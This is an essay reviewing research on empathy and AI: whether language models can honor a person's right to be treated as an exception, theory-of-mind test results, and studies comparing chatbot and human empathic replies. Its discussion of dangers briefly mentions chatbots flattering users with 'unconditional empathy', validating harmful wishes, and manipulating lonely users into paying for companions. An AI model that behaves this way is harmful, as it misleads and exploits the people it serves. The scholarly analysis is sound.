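The right to be an exception doesn't require the decision-maker to feel anything. Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) argue in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* that empathy is still a distinctive way of honoring that right, and that large language models lack it. They use the philosopher Amy Coplan's definition of empathy, which has three conditions. An empathetic person feels something of what the other person feels. She imagines being that person, with that person's history, rather than imagining herself in the same situation. And she keeps sight of her own identity and values while doing so. Someone who tears up just because a stranger is crying meets only the first condition.

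The paper compares empathy with two other ways of understanding people. A judge who relied on correlation would note that people with three missed payments often default. One who relied on a theory of how minds work would reason that a frightened person with no money of her own may miss payments she intends to make. An empathetic judge would try to imagine GH's life from her point of view and look for how she differed from people in similar cases. People can combine all three methods, but Kidder and his coauthors think language models can use only correlation.

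They also explain why the method should matter even when the answer is correct. A lender that decided by coin toss might approve GH, but it wouldn't have honored her right, because her circumstances played no part in the decision.

A language model does fairly well by that test. Kidder and colleagues told GPT-4 about a job candidate rejected for an employment gap, which he said he had spent caring for a terminally ill parent. The model produced a compassionate-sounding list of considerations and, when pressed for a decision, leaned toward reconsidering him. This was an illustration rather than an experiment, with one easy case and no human recruiters for comparison. But a model that reads an applicant's explanation can at least respond to it, which a coin or a traditional credit score can't do. Kidder and colleagues accept that an advanced model could honor the right in this sense. They object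 that it would still be judging people "on paper", whereas a human judge can be present and get to know someone. But Tims understood GH's letter perfectly well with nothing else to go on.

It is also doubtful that GH's excuse depends on empathy. If her partner's control excuses her, it excuses anyone else in the same position. The excuse is therefore a general rule, though a better one than "three missed payments mean a bad risk", and the theory-based method could apply it. Empathy may lead people to notice that they need such a rule, or to ask the question that reveals the abuse, but the paper gives it a larger role than that.

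### What newer models can do

When the 2024 paper appeared, the evidence on whether models understood minds was mixed. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had found that GPT-4 matched seven-year-olds at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such tests made the models fail. For example, a model would predict that a person looking at a mislabeled container would believe the label, even when the container was transparent.

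Later models do much better on standard tests. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave several of them stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, and three got perfect scores. The best human group in the comparison was eight-year-olds, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. On a test of which emotion a situation would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students 0.71. It scored only 14 on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, while the students averaged about 44. The questionnaire relies on self-report, so the low score may reflect how developers trained the model to describe itself.

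Good scores don't show how a model gets its answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with its own account of what they were thinking. This supports the claim that models work by correlation, at least for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

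The results for GPT-5 point the other way. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people, and it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent. This is hard to describe as merely matching a person to similar people in a dataset.

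The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent beliefs separately from reality and that these representations can affect their answers, but that the link to planning actions is still brittle. Another overview, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), attributes many errors of the kind Ullman found to a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs. For example, a model may represent the fact that people can be mistaken but fail to infer that they can see through glass.

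So the premise that language models can use only correlation now looks doubtful. The premise that they lack normative competence is weaker too. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some models, like people, considered both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone had broken it. Recognizing an excuse often takes a similar skill. Neither result affects the claim that models don't share anyone's feelings, or the moral claim that people are owed a judge who does.

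### Bias and accuracy

Human empathy is flawed in some respects. The psychologist Paul Bloom, later D'Cruz's coauthor, compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and ignores everyone else. It is also insensitive to how many people are affected. D'Cruz and his coauthors reply that this narrow focus is bad for distributing disaster relief but exactly what is needed for judging one person's character.

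This answers the complaint about numbers but not the one about bias. People empathize more readily with members of their own group, so officials who rely on empathy will tend to make more exceptions for people like themselves. The flight attendant who dismissed Dr. Cross illustrates the danger, and D'Cruz's work on distrust gives strong reason to expect it. Both papers acknowledge the bias but don't explain how to control it.

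Models have biases of their own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed models less than it sways people, but models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to see victims as morally better people. Such a model might judge GH favorably but might also be easy to fool.

People often forecast less accurately than statistical models. *The Empathy Gap* cites a model that uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates, yet predicts who will fail to appear better than almost all bail judges. This is a serious difficulty for bail, because much of the judge's decision depends on whether the defendant will come back. However, Dyevre (2026) concludes from a review of the research in *Man and Machine* that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

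D'Cruz and his coauthors suggest that courts use the forecasts to help people keep their commitments rather than to justify locking them up. A court that knows who is likely to miss a hearing could send text reminders, or taxi vouchers to people who depend on unreliable buses.

### Being judged by another person

D'Cruz defended the remaining claim, the moral one, on the *Sing for Science* podcast in 2026. The episode page, *Sean Ono Lennon*, lists simulated empathy in courtrooms among the risks discussed. D'Cruz said that someone facing criminal charges would probably prefer a jury of peers to a machine, however sophisticated its algorithm. Wallace quotes him summarizing the case for human courts as "Accuracy isn't everything." Bump reports that he sees something important in appealing to a person "who also has experiences" and who tries to imagine our situation. He also argued that people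 who face a moral dilemma are left with a "moral residue" whatever they choose, and that we would lose something valuable by handing this anguish over to machines.

Some people share this preference. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that most participants interviewed about who should receive donated kidneys didn't want AI to make the final decision. Some worried that it would lack empathy, though others liked its objectivity. Concern about empathy may not fully explain the preference. In *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, Kidder cites an experiment in which people preferred human discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied transparent principles of fairness. They may have objected to the rigidity, which a model that takes people's explanations into account could partly avoid.

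D'Cruz's two arguments can also conflict. If a model wrongly refused fewer trustworthy people than sympathetic officials did, *Humble Machines* would support using the model, while *The Empathy Gap* would still give a reason to keep the officials. Kidder and his coauthors leave open how much accuracy people would give up to have their case assessed with empathy. Less accuracy could mean that someone who would have returned to court is denied bail and spends months in jail.

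Using both is the natural compromise, but it matters who decides when a person steps in. Under the reject option, the system refers a case to a person when its confidence in a prediction is low. GH's file might not have been referred, since three missed payments and a default could yield a confident prediction from a system with no information about her partner. In that case, she would have needed a right to request a human hearing.

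## Empathic AI and the work with psychologists

D'Cruz's papers on AI judges treat a language model's lack of feeling as a serious shortcoming. *In praise of empathic AI*, which he wrote with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom, is much more hopeful about the same models. The three-page paper appeared online in December 2023 and in print in February 2024. D'Cruz and his coauthors set aside the question of whether AI can feel anything and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They think these expressions could relieve a lot of suffering.

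D'Cruz can consistently hold both views. A judge's empathy is supposed to affect her decision, but a man who can't sleep after a funeral and writes to a chatbot wants to feel understood, not to have something decided. The right words may give him that feeling even if no one understands him.

### An unusual group

The four call themselves "an unusual group of collaborators" because they had disagreed about what empathy is, how limited it is, and whether people should be for or against it. Bloom, the best-known critic, argued in his essay "Against Empathy" and later work that empathy's narrow focus and bias make it a poor moral guide.

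Cameron, who leads an empathy lab at Penn State, treats empathy more as a choice, in which people weigh drawbacks against benefits. In a 2019 study, "Empathy is hard work", he and his colleagues found that people avoid empathizing because of the mental effort. If that's right, people could empathize more widely than they do, given a good enough reason. Inzlicht, of the University of Toronto, had worked with Cameron on how people make these choices.

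Bloom and Cameron could agree that AI could help, even if they never settled their dispute about human empathy. If human empathy is biased by nature, an AI that offered kind words to everyone alike would be an improvement. If people ration empathy because it is hard work, an AI would help because it never tires.

D'Cruz had also disagreed with Bloom, defending empathy's narrow focus. The paper doesn't explain how he joined the psychologists, but it acknowledges that the SUNY-IBM alliance supported him. In an interview with Penn State, Cameron said only that people easily start talking with AI as if it were human, and that the questions this raises seemed a good subject for a "short thought paper".

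### The case for empathic AI

The paper's main evidence that AI expresses empathy well is a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. Health professionals compared physicians' answers to 195 medical questions on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's. They preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6 percent of evaluations and found them more empathetic. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) points out, however, that the chatbot's answers were substantially longer. Its four authors add that the professionals were judging as outsiders, and the patients might have reacted differently.

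Other published studies suggest that people often tell virtual agents more than they tell other people, because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. A man with a gambling debt might admit it to a chatbot long before he told his brother. But the chatbot is more likely to keep a transcript, and the authors acknowledge this privacy problem.

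Knowing that the empathy is simulated doesn't always spoil it. Replika, a chatbot designed for intimate conversation, had two million users when the paper appeared, and some of them thought of it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The authors compare this to becoming absorbed in a television character. D'Cruz knew the comparison from his work on the philosophy of art.

On fatigue and favoritism, published experiments support the paper's claims about people, but its claims about ChatGPT come from the authors' own trials, which used prompts modeled on classic empathy experiments.

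| Published findings about people | The authors' own trials of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| They tend to avoid empathizing with strangers. | It readily expressed empathy for strangers. |
| They grow tired and reluctant over time. | Its expressions of empathy did not decline. |
| They empathize more with their own ethnic, racial or religious group. | It expressed empathy equally for different groups. |
| They break rules of fairness to help someone they empathize with. | It declined to do so and cited fairness. |

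The trials covered only one chatbot, ChatGPT, and some of the results are less impressive than they look. Software doesn't get tired, so steady output was to be expected. The fairness finding about people comes from a 1995 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which people who had imagined a sick child's feelings became more willing to move her up a waiting list ahead of others. They believed they could help a real child, while ChatGPT had nothing to give up by being fair.

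### The dangers

The authors say it is dishonest and manipulative to offer people empathic AI without telling them what it is. They also think it is unethical for a technology to work only because its users are naive.

Their other worries apply even with full disclosure. One is that people may get used to a listener who is always patient, and a friend who takes a day to reply and then says he sees both sides may start to seem cold. People might then withdraw from their friends, and AI would worsen the loneliness it was supposed to relieve.

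People might also give less empathy themselves. The authors compare this to relying on GPS until people can no longer find their way across their own city. Someone who has a chatbot write every condolence note may lose the habit of thinking about what the bereaved person is going through. People in caring professions could also lose their jobs. But the authors suggest that AI might help people empathize better if they use it to correct for their own biases and limits.

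Manipulation is another danger, because a person who feels cared for may put the interests of the AI, or of the company behind it, ahead of his own. For example, a lonely user might keep paying for an AI companion he can't afford.

The last danger is empathy for the wrong things. A chatbot that validates every feeling may also validate a user's wish to exploit his partner. The paper cites a press report about a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. It concludes that empathy must come with moral discernment, and that nobody yet knows whether AI is capable of such discernment.

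D'Cruz returned to this point on the 2026 podcast with Sean Ono Lennon. Wallace reports that D'Cruz described chatbots' flattery as "unconditional empathy", which they give however reprehensible the user's message is, and called this problematic for moral development. Empathy as his other papers define it doesn't require giving up one's own values, so a friend can understand why someone wants revenge and still tell him not to take it.

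### Perry's objection

The psychologist Anat Perry, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had argued against empathic AI in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Inzlicht (2024) summarizes her argument in two parts in *The Anti-Anti Approach*. First, AI isn't conscious, so it can't feel anything for the person it comforts. Second, people are often tired, busy or biased, so when someone does make the effort to empathize, the recipient feels special. A friend who drives across town at midnight shows that you matter to him, which a chatbot's reply doesn't show because it would answer anyone at any hour.

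Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom decline to debate whether AI can really empathize. They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, but they call this an open empirical question. They also point out that relying on other people for empathy has its own risks, including bias, exploitation and exhaustion.

Inzlicht later admitted that the title was clickbait. He said the paper was less a celebration of AI than a defense against criticisms that the authors thought "missed the mark".

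Their defense is stronger on effort than on feeling. An experiment can test whether people feel less cared for when a reply took no effort, but it can't settle whether feeling cared for is all that people should want. D'Cruz's later argument that the same payment in the Trust Game can come from very different motives gives Perry some support here. By the same reasoning, kind words from someone who cares differ from the same words from a chatbot, even if both are equally soothing.

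The dispute has been friendly. When Cameron hosted a conference on the subject in April 2024, Perry and Inzlicht shared a panel on empathy, according to the program for the Consortium on Moral Decision-Making's *Empathy, Morality, and AI* (2024). D'Cruz spoke on another, about trust in robots and AI. On the podcast two years later, Perry told D'Cruz and Lennon that chatbots' empathy is "empty". "What we want is not the words; it's what's behind them," she said.

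### The same words under a different label

Perry and her colleagues have tested part of this claim. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received empathic replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a person.

When people thought a person had written the replies, they rated them as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. AI wrote all the replies, so better writing by humans can't explain the difference. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care, as Perry's view predicts. A reply that explains why a situation is upsetting can be accurate whoever wrote it, but "my heart aches for you" is untrue if a chatbot wrote it.

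The result is awkward for *In praise of empathic AI*, which calls for disclosure. If concealment is wrong, the only acceptable version of empathic AI is also the less comforting one. It may still be worth having, because the experiments compared AI's words under two labels, while many people who turn to a chatbot at night would otherwise get no response at all.

### What recipients choose

*In praise of empathic AI* called for research on the people who receive empathy rather than on outside observers. Two of D'Cruz's co-authors followed this up without him. The later empathy papers on Michael Inzlicht's website include work with Cameron, with Bloom and with Perry, but none with D'Cruz.

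*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between a reply from a person and one from AI, and were told truthfully which they were getting. On average, they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said the AI replies made them feel more heard.

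The first three studies used imagined situations. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives in which they would appreciate empathy, and chose a human or AI responder for each. For each participant, the researchers randomly picked one situation for which the person had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen an AI. GPT-4o replied to one, and a stranger recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, replied to the other. When 140 of the participants returned to read their replies, they rated the AI's about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, for both empathy and feeling heard.

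That comparison has a weakness, because each participant's two replies were about different situations, and the participant had chosen which situation went to the human. If people saved their most painful problems for a person, the human responders had the harder job.

The size of AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. AI led by about 0.8 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but by only about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. None of the studies included replies from the recipient's friends or relatives, who would know things about the recipient that a stranger could not.

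The findings on effort partly support Perry's argument. People felt more cared for when they thought the responder had tried hard, and in two of the studies this mattered more for human replies than for AI ones. But they thought AI had put in more effort than the humans. Perhaps they were judging how much work the text seemed to have taken, since the replies presumably took GPT-4o little effort. A few sentences from a paid stranger may not show much effort either. Perry's argument is most convincing when the recipient can see what the other person gave up, as with the friend who drove over at midnight.

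Choosing the reply one would rate lower isn't irrational either. People can prefer a friend's lopsided birthday cake to a bakery's without thinking it tastes better.

AI's lead was larger in Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand's *Empathy on Demand* (2026), in which 431 people imagined being the target of online abuse, including the message "You deserve to die." Each participant read replies from GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional. GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.25 for validating the recipient's feelings, compared with 4.38 for laypeople's and 4.07 for professionals'.

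The study doesn't show that therapists are worse at empathy than the general public. The professionals wrote short replies to a message without context, and they couldn't ask questions or hear the person's voice. The people in the study also hadn't been abused themselves, so the results can't show how a real victim would respond.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

AI may do well in these studies partly because its replies follow a reliable formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the language of thousands of replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. They found that one sequence of tactics fit 83 to 90 percent of AI replies in their first sample and 60 to 83 percent in a second. If someone writes that their sister has stopped calling, a typical AI reply will acknowledge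 how painful the silence must be, add that anyone would feel hurt, and then suggest writing her a letter.

Human replies were more varied. In the first sample, 17 percent of them mentioned that the writer had had a similar experience, while none of the AI replies did. The models also rarely asked a question. A recipient may find one AI reply perceptive but may notice the formula after reading 50. Studies that show people only a few replies can't detect this.

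Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, objects to how researchers have compared AI's empathy with people's. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he notes that the evidence comes from outside raters judging replies to short emotional passages. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), for example, 556 raters preferred AI's replies even to those of crisis responders, but they were reading about other people's experiences. The objection applies less to Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, in which people rated replies about their own lives.

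Thornton attributes AI's high scores to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was remarkably accurate because the errors canceled out. Thornton argues that a language model similarly combines the consoling words of countless people, smoothing away what is clumsy or odd in each. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological Science in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). On this view, the studies compare one person's attempt with a synthesis of many people's, so it isn't surprising that the individual usually scores lower.

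This helps explain AI's success without making AI less useful. Someone in distress can't consult a crowd, so she may well be better off with a model that offers the crowd's best efforts. In his second argument, which is meant to answer this point, Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it. The analogy works best when the use of AI is hidden, since a doctor who passes off a sugar pill as medicine deceives the patient. It is less convincing for a chatbot that is identified as AI, the only kind that D'Cruz and his coauthors defend.

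Perry and Inzlicht now agree on much of the evidence, which they reviewed with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). They conclude that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, lower their ratings when they think AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy, even if they sometimes have to wait for it.

Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, argue that Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom's approach risks turning empathy into a product that people buy from technology companies. They would rather use AI to improve human empathy, for example by having trainees practice on it in role-playing exercises, because any empathy the trainees gained would be their own. But they warn that models carry cultural biases from their training data, so trainees might learn to give still more empathy to people who already receive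 plenty.

Some evidence suggests that coaching helps. Ong described a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages, and the results often earned higher ratings than messages people wrote alone. But in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people who suspected that AI had helped a human writer found the reply less empathic. Disclosure could therefore be a problem here too, since volunteers who admit to having had help may lose some of its benefit.
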